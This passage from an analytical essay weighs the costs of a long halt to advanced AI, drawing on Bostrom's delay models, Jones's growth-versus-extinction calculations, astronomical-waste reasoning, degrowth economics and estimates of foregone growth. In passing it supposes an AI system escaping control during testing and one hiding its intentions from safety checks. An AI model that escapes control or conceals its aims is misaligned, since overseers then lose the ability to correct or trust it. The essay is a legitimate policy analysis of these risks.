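Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a system capable of general intelligence exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his more detailed model, the best course is therefore often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A halt at today's level would put nearly all the waiting before such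 a system exists. Gan's model favours an early pause because it includes the danger of operating a powerful system while researchers study it, whereas Bostrom's places all the AI risk at launch. If a system could escape control during testing, Bostrom's reason for hurrying to that stage is much weaker.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who also objects to the controls an indefinite pause would require, argues that delay greatly harms people alive today and improves safety only slightly. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if AI would have prevented nearly all of those deaths, a year's delay prevents more deaths among people alive today than it causes if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each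 year, the risk falls by two points in the first year, well above that threshold, but by only 0.7 points in the eleventh. If research removes only a hundredth of the remaining risk each year, the reduction never reaches the threshold. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger against a halt of several decades than against a delay of a few years, unless safety research is very slow.

Bostrom's model has too many people dying early in a halt. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the actual rate. The resulting average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but the risk of death actually rises with age, so more of the deaths come later. In the model, 39% of people alive today die during a 20-year halt. If only 20% did, the halt would be better for people alive today whenever an immediate launch carried a risk above about 19%, instead of 38%.

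### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's results come almost entirely from longer life. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk economic growth alone could justify. In his first model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by about 10% and carries a probability δ of human extinction. A planner who weighs everyone's welfare chooses how many years to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

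δ × *v* < *g*,

where *g* is the 10% growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. If δ is 1%, the planner runs the AI until *v* reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the limit is 5, so the planner should shut it down immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

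As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and *v* rises. It rises faster when γ, the measure of this effect in the previous section, is higher. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and *v* reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. The planner therefore runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. The planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%.

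In his second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. The alternative is to live without it forever, with 2% growth and a death rate of 1% a year. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

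When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, while halving the death rate justifies a far larger one. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change people's chance of staying alive, so the gain from lower mortality doesn't shrink as people get richer.

By his formula, the acceptable risk for 10% growth at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to about 12% if the economy stagnated without AI, with zero growth instead of 2%. A temporary halt is easier to justify than a permanent one. Suppose AI halves the death rate, and the alternative to adopting it now is a 40-year halt followed by perfectly safe AI with the same benefits. On Jones's assumptions, the planner should adopt AI immediately only if the risk is below about 17%, compared with 29% if the halt were permanent.

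Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious result. They compare 1.75% growth without an AI takeover with much faster growth in an economy run by AI. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1, but only about 0.28% if γ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

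The 0.28% figure is probably too low. Their results imply that their welfare function makes a year of life worth about 430 years of present consumption when γ is 1.5, compared with six in Jones's model. Anyone who valued life that highly would give up almost everything they consume for a tiny improvement in safety. But both papers support the narrower conclusion that faster growth alone cannot justify a large risk of extinction unless γ is close to 1 or below it. The case from existing people's losses therefore depends mainly on longer life.

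### If AI brings less longevity

If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, Bostrom's maximum acceptable risk for launching now rather than never would fall from 97% to 33%. The optimal delay in the undiscounted model would also grow. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, it would rise from eight months to 11 years. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, it would rise from zero to 74 years.

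Bostrom also has to assume that people would value very long lives. He admits that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. In a version of the model where additional years gradually lose value, the waits become somewhat longer. They would become much longer for someone who thinks that life past about seventy adds little. Bostrom replies that people may think this because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

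Critics objected that he models safety research in detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said progress so far had been slow. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he considers another reason for any pause to come late. People alive today would therefore lose less than his main tables suggest if a halt let researchers keep building specialised medical tools.

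### Leaving out future people

The person-affecting view drew the most criticism. In an online discussion of the paper, critics argued that besides more years for themselves, existing people want their children to live well and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the view the whole truth about ethics and was working out what follows from one part of a more complex position. He added that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

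If extinction is counted as ten times as bad as the loss to people alive today, the optimal wait in Bostrom's undiscounted model rises from eight months to about 26 years, assuming an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. The risk at launch would then be about 1.2%.

Counting only individual survival also has the odd effect of equating a chance of extinction with the certain death of the same share of humanity. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill nine people in ten would then meet his first condition, because the survivors' 1,400 years would average 140 years across everyone alive today. Jones makes the same assumption and acknowledges that many people would consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

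Giving future people more weight can make Jones's planner either more or less cautious. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would live longer too. The increase assumes that refusing AI now means never getting those longer lives. After a temporary halt, most future generations could still have them.

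### Who bears the risk and who gains

The risk of death varies widely between people. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low yearly risk of death that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. By his undiscounted rule, such a person should wait as long as safety research makes any progress, at least until ageing raises their risk. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of about 32%, if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off strengthens the case for speed.

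This argument depends on those people receiving the treatments. If only the rich could afford them, the poor would run the same risk of extinction for little of the benefit. Some critics fear that whoever controls a successful AI could subject everyone else to a life worse than death, an outcome the model leaves out. Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could backfire.

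The people who decide may also want to take more risk than the public does. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and think these leaders' careers suggest they are less averse to existential risk than most people. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. Better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because they could lead such people to deploy AGI sooner.

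## The case that the costs are modest or worth paying

Most defenders of a halt admit that it would have downsides. Scher and colleagues write that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared a halt with the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion at the time. He guessed that the AI industry was very roughly 30 times larger, and said the benefits people expect from AI could be very high.

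The volunteer campaign PauseAI accepts that pausing before the danger is large enough would waste some of AI's benefits, but it thinks the danger is already that large (*Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*). Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds (*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book).

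Supporters of a halt argue that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction, that the world would keep improving during the halt, and that firms and households have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Some philosophers think it would be acceptable to wait far longer than 50 years.

### The price of being late

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated the loss from delay for a utilitarian who counts every possible future life equally. He supposed that an advanced civilization could settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. With 10 billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at once. Each second of delay would then prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

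Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing extinction risk matters more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If that future would last *T* years and every year of it is equally valuable, a delay of *d* years loses a share of *d*/*T*. With *T* at a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1%, about as much as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

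By the same calculation, a 50-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one chance in 20 million. The forum reference article *Astronomical waste* notes that people now often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, although he meant the much smaller loss from delay.

Bostrom's 10 million years describes how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify, not how long humanity could safely wait. At the 0.1% background hazard used earlier, civilization would almost certainly be gone long before then. Lateness itself hardly matters in this calculation, but other dangers during the wait do, so to justify a halt, AI risk must fall by far more than one chance in 20 million.

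A permanent halt would be much worse than a delay. A 1% chance of one loses 1% of the expected future, 200,000 times as much as the 50-year delay. Anyone convinced by Bostrom's argument should therefore care far more about whether a halt makes AI safer and eventually ends than about how long it lasts.

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 essay, identifies four assumptions behind Bostrom's conclusion:

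- Twice as many settled galaxies are twice as good.
- Replacing everyone alive with other people would be no loss.
- Delay does not make the eventual civilization any less valuable.
- A benefit is worth the same however far in the future it comes.

The last assumption greatly affects the result. If people discount the future by 0.1% a year, a 50-year delay reduces the value of everything after it by about 5%, just as a background hazard of 0.1% a year would. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the reduction is 39%, and the halt can be worthwhile only if building AI immediately carries a risk above 39%. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject this kind of discounting for moral questions.

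Barnett particularly doubts that delay leaves the value of the future unchanged. If human values are so fragile that AI could easily miss them, he argues, they could also drift during a very long wait. This is a good objection to a wait of a million years but a weak one to a 50-year halt. He also argues that enforcing a halt for more than a few decades might take a global police state, and that the effects on political culture could outlast the police state itself. East Germans, for example, still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

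### People who would die waiting

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AI should remain a tool under human control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he writes that if humanity waits until general AI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That may be true if "everyone" includes future generations, but about 3 billion people would die during a 50-year halt at present death rates. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

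*Astronomical Waste* already made an exception for this problem. Bostrom wrote that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. His 2026 paper modeled that tradeoff, as the previous section describes.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that people will die during a delay by saying that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". If extinction is nearly certain, as they believe, those people lose almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom's 2026 model also supports a 50-year halt at that level of risk, but not at 10%, which Scher and colleagues already consider unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is that low has to defend the halt by appealing to future generations, or by treating extinction as worse than the individual deaths it involves.

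Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend other ways to help the sick and dying. Biomedical research could continue during a halt, including work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and narrow AI could speed it up. For people medicine could not save in time, they suggest preserving the brain after death until a later technology can revive the person. They think an AI capable of offering immortality could almost surely revive them. Nobody has revived a person this way, so preservation is also a gamble. To make up for much of the loss, it would have to work for a large share of the people who die during the halt.

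They add that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure. Old and ill people might not agree to an early launch, even if they have the most to gain from it. The complaint about consent also applies to a halt, which governments would impose on some people who would rather take the risk.

### A world that keeps improving

Aguirre argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" from a halt. He says medicine and physics do not need a data centre full of digital geniuses, because the world already has millions of capable researchers who could do much more with better tools. PauseAI similarly says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI and most future models would remain legal.

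The cost of a halt depends on how much faster incomes would have risen with general AI, even if they could keep rising without it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, another forum essay, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Most other technologies came to depend on electricity. Without it, people in 1930 might still have been better off than their grandparents, but they would have missed much of what made the decades since 1880 prosperous.

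*Pausing AI is progress* argues that comparisons with past technologies fail because none of them had goals of its own. Superintelligent AI might be more like a rival species, as *Homo sapiens* was to the Neanderthals. This is a reason to think AI is more dangerous than electricity, and a halt could prevent that danger, but it would not reduce the growth lost to the halt.

In these writings, halt advocates worry more about AI taking people's jobs than about ageing societies running short of workers. Scher and colleagues count preventing mass unemployment among a halt's benefits. Aguirre expects even the tools he would permit to displace a lot of labour over a period of years, and thinks some form of universal basic income will probably be necessary. But where the workforce is shrinking, machines could fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty, so a halt there would prevent less unemployment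 and sacrifice more output. The case that the losses are modest is therefore weakest in the countries ageing fastest, unless they have other ways to replace workers.

### The AI that already exists

If firms need decades to learn to use today's models, a halt might do little harm for a long time. Aguirre thinks people have "only scratched the surface" of what current AI can do, though he does not put a number on the remaining gains. Electrification is one precedent for such a lag. The first public power stations opened around 1882, but American factories did not get most of their productivity gains from electric motors until the 1920s.

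A backlog of unused technology eventually runs out. Suppose that under a halt, other sources of growth provide 1% a year, and full use of existing AI adds 20% to income over the first 20 years and nothing after that. The table compares this with a baseline that grows at 2% a year, with both starting from an income of 100.

| | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, with full use of existing AI | 146 | 179 | 197 |
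| Baseline of 2% growth | 149 | 221 | 269 |
| Loss of income from the halt | 1.5% | 19% | 27% |

The 20% is only an illustration. If it is about right, the backlog would make up for nearly all of the loss from a 20-year halt, but a 50-year halt would still leave people more than a quarter poorer than they would have been without one.

Firms would also learn to use existing AI without a halt, so this backlog does not by itself let the halted world catch up. The argument depends on better models also taking a long time to spread, in which case a halt would deprive people of little in its early years. Better models could spread faster if a system that can do a whole job requires less reorganisation than a tool that helps with parts of it.

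*Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a well-designed pause could at first speed up progress outside AI. AI companies now spend heavily on automating their own research. Its author argues that if governments stopped that work, the companies could put the money, data and computing power into fields such as biology and materials science. Without a pause, they might outbid everyone else for computing power to improve AI further.

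Some of this money probably would not move. Investors are paying partly for the chance to own general AI, and many would probably invest less if a halt removed that chance. The essay also concedes that progress in other fields would eventually fall behind what unrestrained AI could have delivered, and that a pause this selective would be much harder to enforce than a limit on large computing projects.

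### The long reflection

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out what it wants before starting ambitious and irreversible projects such as general AI. According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, MacAskill suggested that the reflection should perhaps last "a million years". If a delay that long is acceptable, a 50-year halt is trivial. A million years is only 0.1% of a billion-year future, so by the calculation in *Astronomical Waste*, even that delay would sacrifice little of the future's value.

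But in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord places the long reflection in a safer world than today's, after humanity has brought existential risk down to a low level and can keep it there. This also explains how MacAskill can favour a very long reflection and still fear stagnation. The idea supports patience once the world is safe, but it is little help in judging what would be lost by waiting before then.

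### When the halt would end

Defenders of a halt disagree about what should end it. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to take "the time to do the job properly" and give no date. Scher and colleagues would accept a good track record in alignment research and the agreement of experts. PauseAI asks for provably safe AI under democratic control. Aguirre wants general AI to wait until people can build it in a "guaranteed safe and beneficial way". When he discusses the tools he would allow, he defines a guarantee as a probability with a reason to believe it. If he means the same for general AI, his condition is easier to meet than a requirement for strict proof.

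A halt could last very long if lifting it required proof that AI is safe. Barnett knows of no method that could prove a new AI system safe, especially one that might hide its intentions, and he doubts that researchers could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries. He also points out that temporary bans can become permanent. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. He put the chance of open-ended restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at 10% to 50%, but did not consider a permanent ban particularly plausible.

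PauseAI acknowledges that AI could become taboo and that humanity would then face other existential risks without AI. To prevent this, it proposes stating in advance what would allow development to resume. That would help if officials kept a ban out of habit, but not if the stated condition proved impossible to meet.

Improving hardware could make governments reluctant to lift a halt even after safety research had succeeded. PauseAI quotes an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, computing power would be 16 times cheaper after ten years, 256 times cheaper after twenty and about a million times cheaper after 50. The first developers to resume after 50 years could then make a very large leap at once. PauseAI therefore wants to pause the relevant hardware improvements too, which would make the end of a halt safer but also make the halt more costly for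 every other industry that relies on faster chips.

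## The case that low growth is acceptable: degrowth and steady-state economics

Supporters of a halt usually treat slower growth as a loss worth accepting. Some ecological economists doubt that it is much of a loss for countries that are already rich. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give three common reasons for this doubt in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*: growth uses up energy and materials, extra income does little for people who already have what they need, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway. Three schools of thought draw on these reasons, but their goals differ, and so would their answers to the charge of stagnation.

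### Steady state, degrowth and agrowth

Herman Daly, a former World Bank economist, wanted an economy that stays the same physical size. His *The Economics of the Steady State* defines this as an economy with a constant population and constant stocks of physical wealth, both maintained with a low *throughput*, the flow of energy and materials that society takes from nature and returns as waste. EnvJustice's *steady state economy* (2015) lists the institutions he proposed: quotas on resource extraction, limits on inequality, and some form of population control, such as tradable birth licences. Daly wanted society to get as much benefit as possible from its fixed stock of wealth. He would probably have said that slower growth in material output is no loss, but that a halt to advanced AI is a loss if AI would have helped people live better with the same resources.

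Jason Hickel and Giorgos Kallis defend *degrowth*, a large, planned cut in rich countries' use of energy and materials. *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025), a review in *The Lancet Planetary Health*, describes lower GDP as a probable result of such a plan rather than its goal. The fall could be large. *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (Savin and van den Bergh, 2024) cites a model of Canada in which substantial cuts in greenhouse gases shrink GDP by about half. Degrowth supporters would probably answer that rich countries should produce less anyway, so giving up AI-driven growth would be little sacrifice.

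Jeroen van den Bergh favours *agrowth*, which means being indifferent to GDP. Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" economics similarly aims to meet everyone's basic needs without exceeding environmental limits, whether or not GDP grows. Someone with this view would judge a halt by its effects on health, safety and the environment, not on GDP. This is a weaker defence than the other two, because lost cures would still count against the halt.

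*Post-growth* is now an umbrella term for all of these approaches except, arguably, agrowth, whose best-known advocate is also one of degrowth's sharpest critics.

### What these authors have written about AI

The answers above are inferences, because most of this literature is about the environment. O'Neill and his co-authors, the main exception, found only two earlier studies that connected post-growth with AI. In one, *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) warned of superintelligence emerging under free-market capitalism. The other evaluated one type of machine learning by whether it left people in control of their tools.

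O'Neill and colleagues consider AI an existential risk that could be greater than climate change, but they do not propose a halt. They want caps on data centres' energy use, budgets for computing power, and non-profit or public ownership of AI laboratories. They would favour specialised tools over systems that act on their own. They also think general AI could help a different kind of economy meet people's needs without relying on prices, and a halt would mean forgoing that possible benefit.

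Some degrowth advocates argue that an AI with the goal of "enough" for everyone would be safer than one built to pursue endless growth. But developers would have to solve the alignment problem for either goal. The advocates argue more convincingly that companies would have less reason to race to build advanced AI if they did not have to maximise profit.

Other growth critics have attacked AI without discussing a halt. Brian Czech runs CASSE, a group that campaigns for a steady-state economy. His satirical *Dear AI, It Never Wasn't an "Intelligence Economy"* mocks AI for the land, energy and water it uses. The economist Bill Mitchell, who is researching whether degrowth is compatible with capitalism, titled a 2026 post *AI is fast becoming another control tool of capitalism*.

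If general AI would have caused explosive economic growth, advocates of degrowth and steady-state economics would count much of that growth as damage. O'Neill and colleagues expect the extra production to outweigh any gains in efficiency. Kallis and colleagues cite estimates that in the United States, Britain and some other European countries, higher consumption cancelled between 78% and 101% of the energy saved through efficiency. But several rich countries cut their carbon emissions between 2005 and 2015 while their economies grew, even counting the emissions from imported goods. The environmental benefit of a halt would therefore depend on where the energy for AI-driven growth would have come from.

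### Income and life satisfaction

The claim that rich countries need no more growth draws heavily on the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people report being happier than poorer people, and average reported happiness is higher in richer countries. Over time, however, growth in income has no significant relation to growth in happiness. This may be because people get used to higher incomes, or compare themselves with others who are getting richer too.

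Other researchers dispute the finding. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the countries, length of time and measure of wellbeing a study uses. Growth could also keep raising wellbeing even though each extra dollar adds less. If every doubling of income adds half a point to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, people would be about 0.3 points less satisfied after 40 years of 1% growth instead of 2%, and about one point less satisfied after 40 years of 0.5% growth instead of 4%. If the Easterlin paradox holds, there would be no gap in either case.

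Broader measures also suggest that growth eventually does less good. According to Kallis and colleagues, countries now typically reach the first seven of the United Nations' development goals, which include ending hunger and providing good health care and education, at a GDP of around $15,000 per person in 2011 dollars. The Genuine Progress Indicator, which separates harmful economic activity from beneficial, peaked worldwide in 1978 and has not risen above about $7,000 per person since. But that result depends partly on what the indicator's designers chose to count as harm.

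But falling GDP, as in a recession, makes people unhappier. So the evidence supports accepting slower growth, perhaps even stagnation, much better than it supports accepting decline.

It also does little to answer Bostrom's argument about people who would die waiting for cures, because satisfaction surveys include only living people. Kallis and colleagues point to data from 193 countries that link universal health coverage with longer life. Wider coverage would save many people during a halt by giving more patients existing medicine, but it cannot replace treatments that nobody has invented.

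### The energy needed for a decent life

If people can live well without high incomes, they might also need much less energy. *Decent living energy* is the energy needed to give everyone a good basic standard of living. Kallis and colleagues report that, in the first global model of it, the needs of 10 billion people could be met with an energy supply compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. A separate review of industrial scenarios found that changes in production and demand could cut energy use by 40–60% and material use by 56%.

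These are estimates of what is physically possible, and nobody has achieved it yet. In 2015 data on 92 countries, none did well on 11 social measures, such as life expectancy and employment, while staying within its fair share of six environmental limits, although Costa Rica came close. The models also leave very little room for luxury or inequality.

The decent-living estimates show that people could live well on much less energy than rich countries now use. But they do not cover who would look after a growing number of old people, and an ageing society may have enough energy and still have too few nurses.

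### Paying for pensions and care

Post-growth economists accept that existing welfare states depend on growth. In British social care, for example, costs rise as the population ages and as other industries become more productive, because care homes must compete with those industries for staff. Private owners who want quick profits add to the pressure. Kallis and colleagues list several ways to reduce this dependence, along with critics' objections.

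| Proposal | How it would help without growth | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic services | Free or cheap health care, housing and social care protect people even when output falls | Means tests for some services could create stigma and give people a reason to stay poor |
| Shorter working hours | Sharing out the work prevents unemployment as productivity rises | Higher labour costs could lead firms to replace workers |
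| Wealth taxes | The state gets revenue and limits inequality | Owners may evade the tax or move their money abroad |
| Money creation by the state | The state pays for services without borrowing, then uses taxes to control inflation | Raising taxes when inflation comes may be politically difficult |

Two economic models give these ideas some support. One simulates Canada from 2015 to 2065 and the other France from 2015 to 2050. Each compares a continuation of past trends, a greener economy, and a post-growth plan that includes shorter working hours and more redistribution. In both models, emissions fall much further under the post-growth plan, and employment holds up without growth. Public debt rises, but Kallis and colleagues say it stays sustainable.

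However, both post-growth plans build on a greener scenario in which workers become more productive, and both use part of that gain to shorten the working week. A halt would reduce the gain, and population ageing would use up some of what was left.

Suppose the number of workers falls by 0.5% a year relative to the population, and output per person stays constant. If output per hour grows by 1% a year, a 40-hour week can shrink to about 33 hours after 40 years. If it grows by only 0.5%, the week has to stay at about 40 hours. With no productivity growth, the week would have to lengthen to about 49 hours. Shorter hours are a good answer to unemployment, but in an ageing country with stagnant productivity they would worsen the shortage of workers.

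Creating money to pay carers has the same limit, because it doesn't increase the number of people available to work. Post-growth economists could reply that governments should move workers from less useful industries into care. That would work if people accepted fewer other goods and services, and it would require a much more active state than most rich countries have.

Existing debts are another obstacle. Kallis and colleagues mention a study of ten past economies with little or no growth, in which interest-bearing loans caused problems and rulers occasionally cancelled debts or banned compound interest. Cancelling government debt today would hurt pensioners, because pension funds hold much of it.

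### How good the research is

Savin and van den Bergh reviewed 561 academic studies with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title. They concluded that almost 90% offered opinions rather than analysis. Only 17 used a formal model, 31 analysed quantitative data and 23 analysed qualitative data such as interviews. Many of the case studies were small or unusual, including one of an American ecovillage with around 30 residents. Few studies looked at the economy as a whole, which would be necessary to judge whether a country could manage a long halt.

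The review angered degrowth researchers. Kallis called it "a bad-faith hit piece", and Timothée Parrique, who wrote a long reply, objected to its method, beginning with how it selected studies. That objection has some force, because Savin and van den Bergh searched only titles and so left out the French model described above, which they acknowledge is worth mentioning. Their figures describe work published under a particular label, and useful research on living without growth may appear under other names.

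Neither side is neutral. Van den Bergh promotes a rival view, and Kallis and colleagues call their review an overview by leaders in the field. But the criticism does apply to welfare without growth, because even the more favourable review relies mainly on two national models on that question. In one of them, the French model, inequality falls but the public deficit rises, which Savin and van den Bergh think makes the model politically doubtful.

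### Poor countries and voters

Post-growth authors agree with the common objection that poor countries need growth, and generally say that those countries should produce more until their people can live well. This makes their argument an awkward defence of a worldwide halt, which would also apply to poor countries. A country with a GDP of $5,000 per person would reach the $15,000 level in 28 years at 4% annual growth, but in about 55 years at 2%. Much of its growth could come from adopting technology that rich countries already have, which would remain available during a halt. Missing out on any additional growth from general AI would still be a real loss there, even by post-growth standards.

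Hickel and others argue that rich countries take labour and resources from poor ones through unequal trade, so lower consumption in rich countries could free both for local use. But many poor countries rely on exports for jobs and to pay foreign debts, and Kallis and colleagues admit that these countries could suffer from the fall in demand without policies to protect them.

In rich countries, the main obstacle may be politics. Without growth, governments can give more to one group, such as pensioners, only by taking from another, and the intolerance that Friedman expected from stagnation could make such conflicts worse. Kallis and colleagues cite surveys in which most Europeans favour post-growth. Savin and van den Bergh found few studies of public support, most of which concluded that degrowth policies were not politically feasible. Both findings can be true, since people may like the idea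 in a survey and still vote against a government that cuts their income.

### A planned steady state and an economy that fails to grow

Daly himself warned against treating stagnation as a steady state. In *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy*, he called the depression he thought the world was entering "a failed-growth economy". Daly (2008) compared a growth economy to an aeroplane, which would crash if it stopped in mid-air, and a steady-state economy to a helicopter, which is designed to hover.

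A halt would stop one source of growth without changing birth rates or the pensions, debts and taxes that depend on growth. Daly's steady state has a constant population, while many of the countries facing a halt would have shrinking ones. If everyone lived to 80 and worked from 20 to 65, a constant population would have 33 people of retirement age for every 100 of working age. If births had been falling by 1% a year for a lifetime, there would be 45. Daly's steady state is therefore considerably easier to finance than the shrinking societies that worry opponents of a halt.

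The low-growth defence works best for a rich country with good public services, little inequality and some remaining productivity growth. Kallis and colleagues say that no country is carrying out a post-growth agenda, and that researchers know little about how supporters of one could win power. A government relying on this defence would have to reform its pensions and taxes before growth slowed, or very soon afterwards. Even then, the defence would answer only the objection that low growth hurts living standards. A contented society with low growth could still face the longer exposure to catastrophe that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe.

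## How much growth a halt would give up

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to around ten points. They differ mostly because forecasters disagree about how much human work AI will take over and how long the gains will continue.

Global productivity growth was slowing before anyone proposed a halt. It averaged about 1.4% a year in the 2000s and 1.1% in the 2010s, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). The bank expects about 0.8% a year this decade without a major technological shift.

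### Counting tasks

One of the lowest estimates is by Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he starts from the individual tasks that make up people's jobs. The calculation is short:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

Suppose AI affects about 5% of tasks, the low end of the range in the American studies that the World Bank surveyed, and cuts their cost by 14% on average. Productivity then rises by 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which is the figure the World Bank gives for Acemoglu's study.

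The same formula gives a larger gain under more optimistic assumptions. If AI affects 15% of tasks and makes people 50% more productive at them, the cost of those tasks falls by a third, and the gain is 5% over ten years. That is 0.5 points a year, about seven times Acemoglu's figure. The most optimistic estimate of this kind that the World Bank cites is about one point a year, and it assumes that AI keeps improving and most firms adopt it.

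Official forecasts mostly fall in between. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) thinks AI could raise global growth by 0.1 to 0.8 points a year in the medium term, but its main forecast in *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) includes no direct effect of AI on productivity. For the euro area, European Central Bank staff expect AI to add 0.2 points a year if firms adopt it slowly and 0.3 to 0.4 if they adopt it faster. *Sbohem, pracovní sílo*, a Czech article in e15 on AI and shrinking workforces, points out that ageing will probably subtract more than that from growth there. For comparison, the World Bank cites estimates that electrification added around 0.9 points a year in Europe once factories had adopted it, and that information technology later added about 0.5 points in the United States.

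The forum essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy, above all speeding up research. This is a good reason to think his figure is too low as a forecast for AI in general. But he relies on existing measurements of what AI can do, and people would keep existing AI during a halt. If his figure is right, the economy would therefore still gain most of the 0.07 points during a halt.

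### Weak links

Ian Goldin, an economist at Oxford, gives a different reason to expect low growth from AI. In *From AI boom to economic bust* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he writes that AI could greatly help manufacturing, law and banking, which together make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, but would do little for child and elderly care, construction or hospitality. He calculates that even if AI doubled productivity in the first group, total output would rise by only 20%.

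A 20% rise spread over ten years adds 1.8 points a year to growth, nearly twice the World Bank's optimistic figure. But Goldin overstates the gain from AI by assuming that people would want twice as much law and banking. Doubling productivity in a fifth of the economy frees half of its workers, a tenth of the whole workforce, to do something else. If people want more of everything in the same proportions, those workers spread across all industries, and total output rises by only 11%.

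In its strict form, the "weak links" argument holds that the parts of the economy that improve slowly limit total output. Spending and jobs shift towards these parts as everything else gets cheaper, a process the World Bank calls Baumol's growth disease. Slow steps can limit a firm's output in the same way. Programmers may write far more code with AI, but the firm will not release much more software if people still have to review and test it at the old speed.

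The argument weakens as AI takes over more kinds of work. If AI does a share *a* of all work at no cost and people move to the rest, output in the strict version is multiplied by 1/(1 − *a*).

| Share of work AI takes over | Output multiplied by | Added growth per year if this takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
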